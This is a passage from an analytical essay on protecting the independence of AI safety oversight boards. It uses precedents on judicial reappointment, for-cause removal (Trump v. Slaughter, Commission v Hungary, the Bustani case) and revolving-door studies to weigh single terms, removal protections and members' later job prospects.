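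American officials gave their reasons openly at a meeting of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body. They said that Appellate Body reports Chang had worked on contained long discussions that were not needed to settle the disputes. They also objected to questions at hearings that, in their view, strayed from the issues under appeal. The United States had been a party to some of the cases it criticised.

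The six other members of the Appellate Body replied in a letter that pointed out that its reports were collective work and warned that linking a member's reappointment to particular cases could damage trust in the body's independence. Thirteen former members also wrote to protest, and South Korea and other governments objected. Chang left when his first term ended.

The United States had some grounds for its position. The WTO's rules allowed a member a second term but did not guarantee one, and a power to reappoint means little if governments may never consider a member's work. A judge who habitually decides questions that nobody has asked is arguably doing her job badly. But the United States judged Chang's performance by the content of his rulings, and it was a frequent litigant with an interest in future ones. Whatever its motives, every remaining member could see that a government unhappy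 with a report might block their reappointment.

It is less clear whether the refusal changed what they wrote. The United States continued to accuse the Appellate Body of exceeding its powers, so any change was evidently too small to satisfy the United States. Later it blocked all new appointments, and by December 2019 too few members remained to hear appeals. In 2018 the European Union, China and India had proposed a single term of six to eight years. This change would have removed the power the United States used against Chang, but a government could still have left seats empty.

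The motive is less clear in Robert Watson's case. Watson, an atmospheric scientist, had chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, since 1997. He spoke bluntly about the need to reduce emissions. Member governments elect the chair, and he wanted another term.

In February 2001 a lobbyist for ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could have Watson replaced. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, obtained the memo under freedom of information law and published it in April 2002. That month the US government backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, and the panel elected him over Watson by 76 votes to 49.

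The documents show that ExxonMobil wanted Watson out and told the White House so. The American government's support for his rival is also on the public record. It is reasonable to suspect that the government acted because ExxonMobil had asked, but this is an inference. Officials in the new administration had their own reasons to dislike Watson's message, and more than a year passed between the memo and the vote. The other governments' motives are even harder to establish. The United States had only one vote, and many developing countries may have sincerely preferred Pachauri, who became the first chair from a developing country.

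The panel continued to speak out after Watson's defeat. Pachauri later became an outspoken advocate of cutting emissions, and in 2007 the panel called climate warming "unequivocal". Hundreds of scientists write its reports, and few of them hoped to become chair. An appointer can probably do more damage by refusing to renew a member of a small board, where every other member also depends on being renewed.

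### The judicial trilemma

Strasbourg judges sign their dissents, while members of the Appellate Body published theirs anonymously. Research on international courts connects such rules with the length and renewability of terms in the "judicial trilemma". According to this trilemma, a court's designers want independence, accountability and transparency, but the court can have at most two of them in full. Independence means that judges are free to decide on the facts and the law. Accountability comes mainly through decisions on reappointment. Transparency has the narrow sense that outsiders can identify how each judge voted.

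If judges can be reappointed and their votes are public, governments know whom to punish, which threatens the judges' independence. Hiding the votes protects judges but gives up transparency. Single terms let judges vote openly without risking their seats, but governments lose their main way of holding them to account.

| Court | Term | Individual votes | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | Nine years, renewable | Public | Some independence |
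| European Court of Human Rights since 2010 | Nine years, single | Public | Some accountability |
| Court of Justice of the European Union | Six years, renewable | Secret | Transparency |
| WTO Appellate Body | Four years, renewable once | Anonymous | Transparency |

Renewable terms can put judges' independence at risk if they value another term, though not every judge will necessarily give way. Interviews with 19 current and former international judges and court officials suggest that judges recognise the risk and take steps against it.

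In the negotiations over the EU court's design, a Belgian delegate objected to the French proposal for six-year renewable terms because it would leave judges at the mercy of ministers. He asked for nine years and lost. The negotiators also barred judges, who vote in private, from publishing dissents. Partly to make up for this, they created the post of Advocate-General, whose holder publishes a separate, signed opinion explaining how the court should decide.

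Secret voting may protect judges less than the trilemma implies. *Shaping the bench*, by Hermansen and Naurin, found that governments considered judges' ideology and likely influence on the law when deciding on reappointments to the EU court. Secrecy did not prevent governments from dropping judges on ideological grounds. A government can guess a judge's views without a record of votes by considering which government first sent her or reading the judgments she took the lead in drafting. Chang's case shows a similar weakness. The Appellate Body's opinions were anonymous, but the names of the three members who heard each appeal were public, and the United States held Chang responsible for the reports of panels on which he sat.

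When a safety board must publish its reasons, its members find it harder to conceal their views from whoever reappoints them. Suppose an AI developer appoints and reappoints a five-member board, and the board finds a model unsafe. The company will know whom to drop if the members sign the report, or if they leave it unsigned but are unanimous. Leaving it unsigned can protect them only when they disagree, and even then a distinctive technical argument may reveal who wrote it. Members might respond by publishing shorter and vaguer reasons, which would make the board less useful to outsiders.

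The board could copy the EU court and ask a named technical adviser to publish an analysis while the members vote in secret. This might tell the public more, but the adviser would then face the pressure instead if the company could decide whether to renew her contract, so she would need a secure term.

For a board of this kind, ending reappointment is better than hiding votes. Publishing reasons also restores some accountability, because other experts can check and criticise the members' work, even though they can't remove anyone. The trilemma is most severe when the overseen party decides who is reappointed. If a neutral body decided instead, it could read signed reports with less risk to the members' independence.

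### What single terms cost

Reappointment can reward hard work as well as obedience. At the EU court, Hermansen and Naurin found that governments were more likely to keep influential judges when the court gave out important positions selectively and openly. Judges know which of their colleagues do good work, so governments can learn from whom they choose for these positions. According to *Shaping the Bench*, reappointment rates remain high because governments need judges who can turn their preferences into law. The paper uses this evidence to challenge the belief that renewable terms weaken judicial independence.

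This is a serious challenge to single terms, but it applies poorly to a safety board. A government that wants influence in the EU court has reason to keep an able judge, because a weak one would have little effect on the law. A developer that wants to avoid restrictions may gain nothing from an able critic on its board and may prefer to replace her with someone ineffective. The study also found that governments considered ideology as well as ability when deciding whether to reappoint judges, so renewable terms reward effort but also create the pressure that single terms remove.

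Effort also does not clearly collapse when members cannot be reappointed. Judges at Strasbourg wrote more separate opinions, which are optional extra work, after single terms came in. These opinions are only a partial measure of effort, since a judge could write lively ones while neglecting routine cases. A board can also reward effort without involving the appointer. The members could elect their own chair and decide who leads important investigations, which would give an ambitious member a reason to impress her colleagues.

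Single terms also force experienced people to leave. When the Parliamentary Assembly elected five new Strasbourg judges in 2015, ECHR Blog's *Five new judges elected to court* (2015) described the loss of experience as regrettable, especially the departure of Josep Casadevall of Andorra, a vice-president who had served since 1996. Under the present rules, no judge can serve for 19 years as he did. If a board replaces its members at a steady rate, their average experience is about half a term, which is two years with single four-year terms and four and a half with single nine-year terms. A four-year term might end just as a member has learned how a developer tests its models and which questions its engineers avoid.

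In a field that changes this fast, a member's expertise may go out of date during a very long term. A member who began a nine-year term in late 2017 would have taken office before OpenAI released its first GPT model. She could have kept up with the technology, but the appointer couldn't have been sure of that when it chose her. About six or seven years may be a better compromise for an AI board, though no study has tested the right length. Permanent technical staff could preserve knowledge when members leave, provided that the overseen party doesn't control their jobs.

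Staggered terms spread out the loss of experience. With 46 judges and nine-year terms, Strasbourg would replace about five judges a year if the end dates were evenly spaced, but the Council of Europe's *Information note on the terms of office of judges* (2025) lists at least 13 terms that ended in 2024, including those of all five judges whose election ECHR Blog had reported in 2015. Long single terms can therefore still lead to a sudden loss of experience when many members start together.

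The members of a new safety board all start at once, so the board has to stagger their terms deliberately. Five founding members could draw lots for terms of two, four, six, eight and ten years, with every successor serving ten. One seat would then open every two years, and a new chief executive would need at least four years to choose a majority. No founder should be eligible for another term, however short the first, because the member who drew two years would otherwise feel pressure to win reappointment almost immediately.

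Single terms also leave members worrying about their next job, sometimes with decades of work ahead of them. According to the Council of Europe's list, Julia Laffranque of Estonia was 46 when she left the European Court of Human Rights after nine years, and Nona Tsotsoria of Georgia was 45. Members close to retirement have less to fear, but a board made up only of them would exclude many of those who know current AI systems best.

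The drawback of single terms that is hardest to avoid is that a bad appointment is difficult to correct. If terms are renewable, the appointer can decline to renew a lazy or incompetent member without having to prove anything against her. With a single nine-year term, she may stay for most of a decade. Çalı and Cunningham, in *Judicial Self-Government and the Sui Generis Case*, suggest that limited accountability at Strasbourg may result directly from judges' independence after their election.

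Staggered terms limit the damage one poor member can do, since better colleagues keep arriving, but they don't remove her, and they don't help much if the overseen party chooses all her successors. Even so, a single term is usually safer when the overseen company appoints the board. The company can already pick people it likes, and a few disappointing members are a smaller danger than a whole board that wants its approval. A renewable term is easier to defend when an outside body with no stake in the findings makes the appointments, because that body has more reason to drop members for poor work than for unwelcome conclusions.

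## Removal before the term ends

A single nine-year term protects a member only if nobody can cut it short. If the appointer can dismiss her at any time, she in effect faces a reappointment decision every day, and she has the most to lose at the start. Suppose each year in office is worth 20 units to her and publishing a critical report would raise her chance of dismissal by 30 percentage points. She expects to lose 48 units by publishing with eight years left, but only 6 with one year left. The hope of reappointment has the most influence near the end of a term, so a member with a renewable term and no protection from dismissal never has a safe period in which to publish.

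### Four ways to end a term

An appointer who can dismiss a member at will does not have to give a reason, so the member has nothing to dispute. If removal is allowed only for cause, the appointer must give a reason and may have to defend it in court. But an appointer who wants a member gone can search her expense claims and old tax returns for a reason, or cite a conflict of interest she forgot to declare. Even a true accusation is a pretext if the appointer would have overlooked the same fault in a more agreeable member. This is hard to prove on a board of five where nobody else has committed the same fault, because there is no other case to compare.

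The appointer can also abolish the body. American federal judges have life tenure, but in 1802 a new Congress abolished sixteen judgeships that its predecessor had created the year before, and the judges lost their posts without anyone dismissing them. A company that dissolves its safety board has to explain why it no longer needs one. A reorganisation is easier to defend because the work continues. The company might merge the safety board with its privacy board, end the old posts and reappoint only the members who caused no trouble. Some reorganisations are sensible, so outsiders may struggle to identify those intended to remove members.

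The power to remove a member can influence her even if the appointer never uses it. The US Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) makes this point about the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, whose governors serve 14-year terms and can be removed only "for cause". In August 2025 President Trump tried to remove Governor Lisa Cook, saying she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements. No president had tried to fire a governor in the bank's 111 years. Semafor's *Supreme Court says Trump can’t fire Fed governor — for now* quotes Cook calling the charge "a manufactured pretext" for punishing her decisions on interest rates.

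By five votes to four, the Court let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continued, because the president had not given her proper notice of the evidence and a chance to answer it. The Court did not decide whether the accusation was true or would be sufficient cause. The majority also refused to let the president alone decide what "cause" means. It said that cause depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. The majority reasoned that if any past misstep were enough, knowing this would affect what a governor said and how she voted.

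### American law after *Slaughter*

Most other American agencies have lost the protection that Cook still has. It dated from *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. President Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner who opposed his policies, although the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his pay. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate, holding that Congress could protect the commissioners because their work was mainly "quasi-judicial" and "quasi-legislative" and so did not involve the president's executive power.

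Congress then created many more agencies on the same model. It did not explicitly protect the members of some, such as the Federal Election Commission, from removal, but for decades presidents and courts generally acted as if it had. Such a custom can protect members well until a president decides to ignore it.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Trump has dismissed dozens of officials with for-cause protection since his second term began in January 2025. In March 2025 he fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of misconduct, but said their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. His lawyers argued that the protection itself was unconstitutional, so he needed no pretext.

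The Supreme Court agreed in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the same day as Cook's case. By six votes to three, it held that FTC commissioners' protection from removal without cause violates the separation of powers, and it overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so people who exercise it for him must answer to him, which lets voters hold him responsible. It classed the FTC's powers to write binding rules, decide cases against companies and sue them in court as executive.

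Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on the old rule when it gave agencies their powers. The majority replied that shielding officials from the president often just makes them more subservient to Congress. The majority has a point, because a protected commissioner may still depend on legislators for her budget. But she seems less dependent on them than she would be on someone who could dismiss her at any time.

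The ruling has exceptions, some of them still undefined. The Court treated the Federal Reserve separately because it resembles the first national banks, which were largely free of presidential control. It also accepted that some offices carry no executive power. It left open whether the rule covers judges on specialised courts such as the Tax Court, and it did not directly decide whether a president can dismiss lower-ranking officers appointed by an agency head. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the history was far less clear than the majority claimed, and she asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule.

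Justice Gorsuch voted with the majority but pointed out that the agencies keep all their powers, which the president can now direct. A company out of favour could face several agencies acting together. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris* (2026) criticises the majority for ignoring this consequence. A president who wanted an AI developer to succeed could also dismiss officials at every agency that obstructed it.

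### What Congress can still do

If Congress created a federal AI safety board that could block the release of a model, write binding rules on testing and fine developers, the president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will under *Slaughter*. A board that only investigated and reported to Congress would have a better chance of keeping for-cause protection. The majority accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist with its own functions, and it cited an earlier case that distinguished gathering information from suing people. Congress may therefore have to limit the board's powers to protect its members from dismissal at will.

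Even the weaker board's protection from removal is uncertain. The Court declined to define the limits of executive power, which might include the legal power to make developers hand over test results. Members would also have reason to please Congress, which would now appoint them.

For a board with stronger powers, the Congressional Research Service suggests several indirect protections. The Senate could refuse to confirm unsuitable nominees. Congress could require a quorum, meaning a minimum number of members present, or a supermajority vote. On a board with three members from the president's party and two from the other, a four-vote rule would require at least one minority vote for every decision.

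When a board needs a minimum number of members or votes to act, a president can stop it from acting by removing members. When Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, he left it with two members, one short of the three it needed to decide cases. If a five-member AI safety board needed four votes to act, a president who wanted lenient oversight could block it by dismissing two members.

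The law could instead bar companies from releasing a high-risk model without the board's approval. An empty board would then delay releases, giving the industry a reason to press for new members. Congress could also require staff to publish test results after 60 days unless the board voted to withhold them. Dismissing members would then not be enough to keep the results secret, although the president could still appoint replacements who voted to withhold them. Neither rule limits whom the president can dismiss, but a court might object if the rules effectively took control of the board away from him.

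A duty to explain dismissals would offer less protection. American law requires presidents to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies. Trump removed about 17 of them in January 2025 without that notice. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

### "Complete independence" in Europe

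The European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive required each country to have an authority that supervised the use of personal data "with complete independence". Germany argued that the authorities only had to be independent of the organisations they supervised, and that state scrutiny was merely internal monitoring. Bloomberg Law's *The Independence of EU Data Protection Authorities* explains that the European Commission read the requirement more widely, as freedom from all outside influence. The EU's Court of Justice sided with the Commission in 2010. In a later case against Austria, the Court objected that the authority was formally part of the civil service, which could make it appear partial (Peers, 2014).

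András Jóri became Hungary's data protection supervisor in September 2008 for a six-year term, but had to leave almost three years early when Hungary reorganised its authority. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Hungary* (2014), a new constitution and a new law replaced his post with a National Authority for Data Protection on January 1, 2012. The new authority took over his tasks, including his open files. The prime minister proposed Attila Péterfalvi to lead it, and the president appointed him for nine years. Hungary said that the change of model justified ending Jóri's term early and that he had not wanted to lead the new authority.

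The Court ruled that ending the Hungarian data protection supervisor's term early was itself a breach. According to SCL's *Data Protection Independence for Supervisors*, the judges feared that a supervisor whom the government could force out early might slip into "prior compliance with political powers", working out what the government wanted and doing it before anyone asked. Peers compares this to self-censorship. Hungary was therefore free to redesign its authority, but independence required it to let the supervisor finish his term unless it had grounds for removal under rules that already applied.

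Under this reasoning, a dismissed official does not have to prove what the government intended. Prior compliance leaves little evidence, because if a supervisor never opens an investigation, nobody has to threaten her or make her change a draft. The Court treated the early end of Jóri's term as the violation, so it did not matter whether he had ever softened a decision.

Jóri never got his post back. Hungary argued that reinstating him would mean removing Péterfalvi early, which would repeat the breach. The Court did not accept this as a reason to reject the case, and it refused to limit the ruling's effects over time. In *The EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was*, Privacy Laws & Business took this refusal to imply that Jóri should return, but Péterfalvi stayed. A government can therefore keep a removed member out by filling the new post quickly and then citing the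 new appointee's independence.

The European and American courts had different ideas of what an independent body is for. The American majority saw the FTC as part of how the president enforces the law, so it wanted a clear line of command to someone voters could remove. The European Court was enforcing a law that protected individuals' rights, including against their own governments. An AI safety board could reasonably fit either description. But the European standard comes from data protection law and would not automatically cover such a board, which would need a similar guarantee in its own founding law.

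### What José Bustani won

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks whether countries comply with the treaty banning such weapons. Its member states appointed him in 1997 for four years. In May 2000, a year before that term ended, they extended his term by acclamation until May 2005.

On March 21, 2002 the United States, a major funder, asked the organisation's Executive Council to call on Bustani to resign. The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* records that 17 members supported the motion, 5 opposed it and 18 abstained, well short of the required two-thirds of all members. The United States then called a special session of all the member states. On April 22 they dismissed him with immediate effect by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions, so slightly fewer than half of the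 states present voted for his removal.

The stated reason for removing Bustani was a lack of confidence in him. The organisation later said that some states had doubted his management in 2000 and had renewed his term only because there was no other candidate. Bustani replied that a year would have been long enough to find one, since the organisation found his successor in two months. He has also said that the United States wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the treaty, which could have led to inspections there and weakened the case for war. Poor management and his efforts to bring in Iraq could both have contributed to his removal, and a charge as vague as lack of confidence makes it difficult to tell how much each mattered.

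Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. The OPCW argued that his dismissal was a political decision that no tribunal could review. In July 2003 the tribunal set the dismissal aside. It reasoned that a fixed term helps protect the head of an international organisation, and that letting the appointers end it at their discretion would expose officials to pressure and political change.

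Bustani won his pay for the rest of the term, less what he had earned elsewhere, plus €50,000 for moral injury and his legal costs. He had asked for €1 million for moral injury, which he planned to give back to the organisation for its work with developing countries. The ruling also established that the states had acted unlawfully, which might make them more careful with later directors-general. But Bustani did not return to office, and he had asked only for money and the annulment of the decision, not for reinstatement. About three years of one official's salary was also a small sum for the governments that wanted him gone.

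Humphrey's estate had won money in much the same way. A court order that keeps a member in her seat during the case is worth more, because it lets her continue the work that may have led to her removal. Cook had such an order. A lower court granted Slaughter one too, but the Supreme Court suspended it, so she was out of office long before she lost her case. A safety board's charter could provide that a dismissal takes effect only after an independent body confirms it, so that the appointer would gain nothing from acting quickly on a weak case.

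### Counting early departures

Written protections can be a misleading guide to how secure members are. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) compared the law with practice in up to 72 countries. It scored central bank laws on matters such as the governor's term and the grounds for dismissal, and measured practice by turnover, the average number of changes of governor per year. Argentina's turnover was 0.93, so its governors lasted about 13 months on average.

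Stronger legal independence for central banks was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing countries. Developing countries that changed governors more often tended to have higher and more variable inflation. One explanation is that their governments often ignored the law or found a way to make governors resign. But a crisis that raises inflation can also lead to a governor's removal, so the causation probably runs partly in the opposite direction.

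Low turnover doesn't necessarily show independence either, since a governor who always obeys the finance minister may keep her job for decades. Cukierman and Webb therefore later looked at how often governors left within six months of a change of government. Such departures are better evidence of political removal, although a governor may choose to leave with the politicians who appointed her.

Outsiders could keep a similar count for AI safety boards. If five members serve six-year terms and nobody leaves early, the board will replace about 0.8 members a year. Two departures a year would mean an average stay of two and a half years. With so few members, one illness or job offer could change the figure a lot, so a record of who left early, what they had recently published and whether the company had just changed its chief executive would be more useful. Even this record would be hard to interpret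 if confidentiality agreements stopped former members from explaining why they left.

### Copying the protections into a company

Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, proposed that AI developers borrow the structure of agencies such as the Federal Reserve. His main example was OpenAI, whose Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group. That group decided what to pass on to the company's leaders and board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, and nothing in the company's framework protected them from removal. Information the board might use to restrain the chief executive therefore came through people he had chosen and could dismiss.

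Caputo suggested that the board should have to approve appointments to these groups, that their members should have protection from removal, and that a separate fund should pay for their work. He accepted that safety staff whom the chief executive could not easily dismiss would slow decisions and use money that could go elsewhere. He thought outside regulation would still be necessary.

*Slaughter* doesn't stop a private company from doing any of this, because it concerns the president's constitutional powers. The majority's main argument, that voters can punish a president for what his officials do, also applies poorly to a company, because the people whom an unsafe AI system might harm cannot vote out a developer's chief executive. Caputo makes a related point, that a president is at least supposed to serve the public, while an AI developer's duty to the public can conflict with its interest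 in profit.

Enforcement is the harder problem. A board dominated by the chief executive may approve his candidates and accept whatever cause he gives for removing them. Formal authority over him may not be enough either. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and soon lost their own seats. If a court finds that a company has broken its promise, it will usually award damages and leave the dismissal in place, much as happened to Bustani. The company might also amend its charter before dismissing a member.

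Membership of OpenAI's advisory group rotated every year, so protection from removal would have lasted at most 12 months without longer terms. Companies also reorganise often. Caputo reports that almost half of OpenAI's AI safety researchers left after the change of board, and that much of their team structure disappeared. A rule against dismissing individuals would not have kept those teams together. A stronger clause would cover dismissal, transfer and the closure of the group, and the company would need an outside party's consent to change it.

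### Removing members who do the job badly

Some members will deserve to be removed. Suppose one appointee in ten is incompetent. A board of five then has a 41 percent chance of including at least one incompetent member, but less than a 1 percent chance of having an incompetent majority. Removal at will would deal with the one poor member, but it would put all five under pressure. This favours protecting members from removal at will, provided there is a workable way to remove those who are incompetent.

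Narrow grounds for removal are hard to abuse but let some bad members stay. Under the Hungarian rules that applied to Jóri before the reorganisation, parliament could force a supervisor out only by a two-thirds vote, and only on grounds such as neglecting his duties for more than 90 days or falsifying his declaration of assets. A supervisor who worked every day but didn't understand the work would probably have kept his post. The FTC's statute allows removal for "inefficiency", which would cover him, but an appointer could also use that ground against a careful member whose reviews delayed a product. A safety board could define poor performance by things others can check, such as missed meetings, unfinished reviews and undeclared payments from developers.

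It also matters who judges the accusation. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Under the rules set out in *Commission v Hungary*, the European Parliament, the Council or the Commission could ask for the supervisor's dismissal, but only the Court of Justice could order it. A developer could similarly leave the decision to an outside arbitrator, as long as the developer did not choose the arbitrator alone.

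Some courts leave removal to the other members. At the European Court of Human Rights, a judge can be dismissed only if two-thirds of the other judges decide that she no longer meets the conditions of office. At the International Court of Justice, the other judges must be unanimous. Colleagues know whether a member prepares, and they have less reason than a government or company to punish an unwelcome finding. But they may be unwilling to remove a friend.

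On a small board appointed by the company, letting only colleagues remove a member may offer her little protection. If four of five members are lenient and find the fifth a nuisance, they can expel her even if the rules require all four to agree. It would be better to let colleagues bring a complaint and have an outside arbitrator decide it, with the member keeping her seat and her access to information until then. If she were accused of leaking secrets, the arbitrator could suspend her access for a few weeks. The company should also have no say in choosing her replacement. It would then gain less from removing a critic, because her successor might be just as critical.

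## Later jobs as a reward or a threat

A member who cannot be reappointed or easily dismissed will still leave the board one day, and may already have her next job in mind. If she hopes to work for the AI developer she oversees, she has a reason not to annoy it now. This is true even if nobody mentions a job, because she knows which companies hire people like her and can guess how they would react to a harsh report.

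A lost job offer is also harder to detect than a lost seat. Everyone can see when an appointer declines to renew a member. But if a company decides not to hire her because of her report, it doesn't contact her, and she won't find out whether the report or her CV was the reason.

A board member's next job may come from whoever appointed her or from a party she oversees, and the two prospects create different incentives. A minister who can promote her to run an agency gives her a reason to say what the minister wants to hear, which may be that AI companies are behaving dangerously. A developer that might hire her usually gives her a reason to be lenient, at least towards that developer.

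### Judges who hope for promotion

Judges on the US federal courts of appeals have life tenure, so they need nothing from the president to keep their jobs. But some hope the president will promote them to the Supreme Court. In *Courting the President*, Black and Owens (2016) tested whether this hope affects their votes. They identified the contenders from presidents' formal or informal short lists of possible nominees. A judge may not know that she is on a list, but she has good reason to suspect it.

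Black and Owens compared how appeals judges on the short list for the Supreme Court voted while a seat was vacant with how they voted at other times. During a vacancy, a short-listed judge's predicted probability of voting for the president's ideological position rose from 42 to 51 percent. The probability of voting for the United States when it was a party to the case doubled, from 27 to 54 percent. They found no such changes among appeals judges who never made a short list.

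Contenders' underlying views can't easily explain this, because those views presumably don't shift whenever a justice retires. However, presidents may build their lists partly from what judges do during a vacancy. Some judges would then count as contenders because they had voted the president's way, and the estimates would be too high.

The probability that a contender would dissent also rose during vacancies, from 8 percent to 18 percent. Black and Owens think a dissent lets a judge show the president where she stands. Ambition therefore doesn't always keep people quiet. If a minister wants to look tough on AI companies, an ambitious member of the minister's panel may exaggerate a minor fault.

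A single vacancy can influence many people. R Documentation's *Data from Black and Owens (2016)* lists 68 contender judges, but a president can give each vacant seat to only one of them. An appointer could influence a whole AI board with one attractive post, especially by telling members that they are being considered. The Week's *How Trump wields unprecedented control over America's judiciary* argues that, by publicly naming possible nominees, President Trump encouraged judges to pander to him.

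### Going easy on a future employer

People often call the movement of staff between public bodies and the industries they regulate the "revolving door". Some predict that officials will be lenient with companies they hope to join, while others expect them to be strict to show future employers how skilled they are.

Some of the best evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office, where many examiners later join the law firms that file patent applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018; working paper revised in 2024) linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners who left for a law firm had granted it 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents than they granted other firms, a difference of about 8 to 12 percentage points.

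The comparison accounts for how generous each examiner generally was and how successful each firm was with other examiners. Examiners also couldn't pick strong applications from a favoured firm, since the office assigns applications almost at random within each technical specialty. But an examiner might admire a firm's work, approve its applications for that reason and later apply for a job there. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked for signs that the prospect of a job itself influenced examiners' decisions.

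They found that the leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners also granted about 5 percentage points more patents to other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, presumably because they wanted to work in that area and didn't yet know which firms would have a vacancy. Patents granted to an examiner's future employer later received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations, which suggests that examiners were approving weaker applications.

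None of this requires a deal, as Tabakovic and Wollmann stress. A tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern.

Credit analysts, who judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, sometimes move to companies they have rated. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared analysts' ratings with those from other agencies. They found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but not the ratings of other firms they covered. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at roughly 10 percent of a standard deviation in ratings.

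### Being strict to show skill

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, often leave to defend companies against it. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounts, filed between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of the lawyers later joined private law firms. They measured how strict each lawyer was by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal proceedings, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally.

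Lawyers who left the SEC for firms that specialise in defending clients against it had been stricter while at the SEC. Compared with joining a firm in the middle of the range of specialisation, joining one at the 75th percentile was associated with 28 percent higher damages in the lawyer's SEC cases, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. This fits the idea that such firms want people who know how to win difficult cases.

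On some measures, though, enforcement was weaker when lawyers who later joined specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or when the firms they joined had many former SEC staff. The firms may have valued these lawyers' contacts more than their courtroom skill.

The study also excludes cases that the SEC never brought. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer might persuade her colleagues to drop an investigation, which would leave no lenient outcome to measure. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect signs of this in cases with heavy media coverage, where lawyers probably had less freedom to drop charges, and found none. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before litigation. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving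 Elites*, call the research on whether the revolving door weakens the SEC inconclusive.

### Why the results differ

A patent examiner deals directly with the law firm that may hire her, and the firm benefits when she grants its applications. An SEC lawyer who wins heavy damages hurts the defendant, but the law firm she later joins may have had no part in the case, and it might even get more work if companies fear the SEC. Employers can also easily see her skill in the damages she wins, whereas an examiner who correctly rejects a weak application mostly disappoints the firm that filed it.

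Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms, while deHaan and colleagues measured how strict lawyers were on average. That average could miss a lawyer who was strict overall but spared one favoured firm.

Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, found both effects among 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's. She judged their accuracy by the corrections a separate team at Moody's later made to 24,406 of their ratings. More accurate analysts were more likely to get jobs at the prestigious investment banks that sold the securities. The prospect of such a job also seemed to make analysts work harder. A rise of one standard deviation in their chance of being hired improved their accuracy by 38 to 44 percent.

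General optimism didn't help an analyst get a bank job, but optimism about a particular bank's deals made that bank more likely to hire her. ProMarket reports that, in Kempf's data, analysts' work on their future employers' securities also began to deteriorate in their last year at Moody's. The hope of an industry job can therefore make someone better at her work in general but more lenient towards the company she wants to join.

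A member of a safety board that oversees one developer may never judge any other company's conduct. She can show that developer her skill without publishing anything. If she finds a subtle flaw in how it tests its AI models, she could impress its engineers by explaining the flaw privately, then describe it only vaguely in the public report. Hoping for a job there could make her better at finding problems but less willing to tell outsiders about them.

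### Moves in AI

Few people can judge whether a developer has tested an advanced AI model properly, and many of the jobs that use this skill are at developers, which pay far more than public bodies can. The US government's AI testing centre gets only $10 million a year for all its work, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Leniency toward possible future employers can appear even when the difference in pay is moderate. Patent examiners typically earned $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, while private practice offered about $100,000 to $160,000.

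Demand for former overseers may grow as governments pass more AI laws. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports that American companies appoint 10.3 to 28.9 percent more former regulators after regulation of their business rises by one standard deviation.

Several people have moved from overseeing AI to working for a developer. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year. In January 2026, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission. In August, Anthropic made him its first chief global affairs officer. Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief* says he was stepping down from the four-person trust to take the job, which reports to the company's president.

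Anthropic had clear reasons to want Cuéllar. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's Pentagon blacklisting and disputes over export controls, and Cuéllar had been an Obama White House adviser, a California Supreme Court justice and head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. His move shows the other trustees that a senior job at the company is possible, though, like Paul Meister's later posts with Ronald Perelman's companies, it isn't evidence of earlier leniency.

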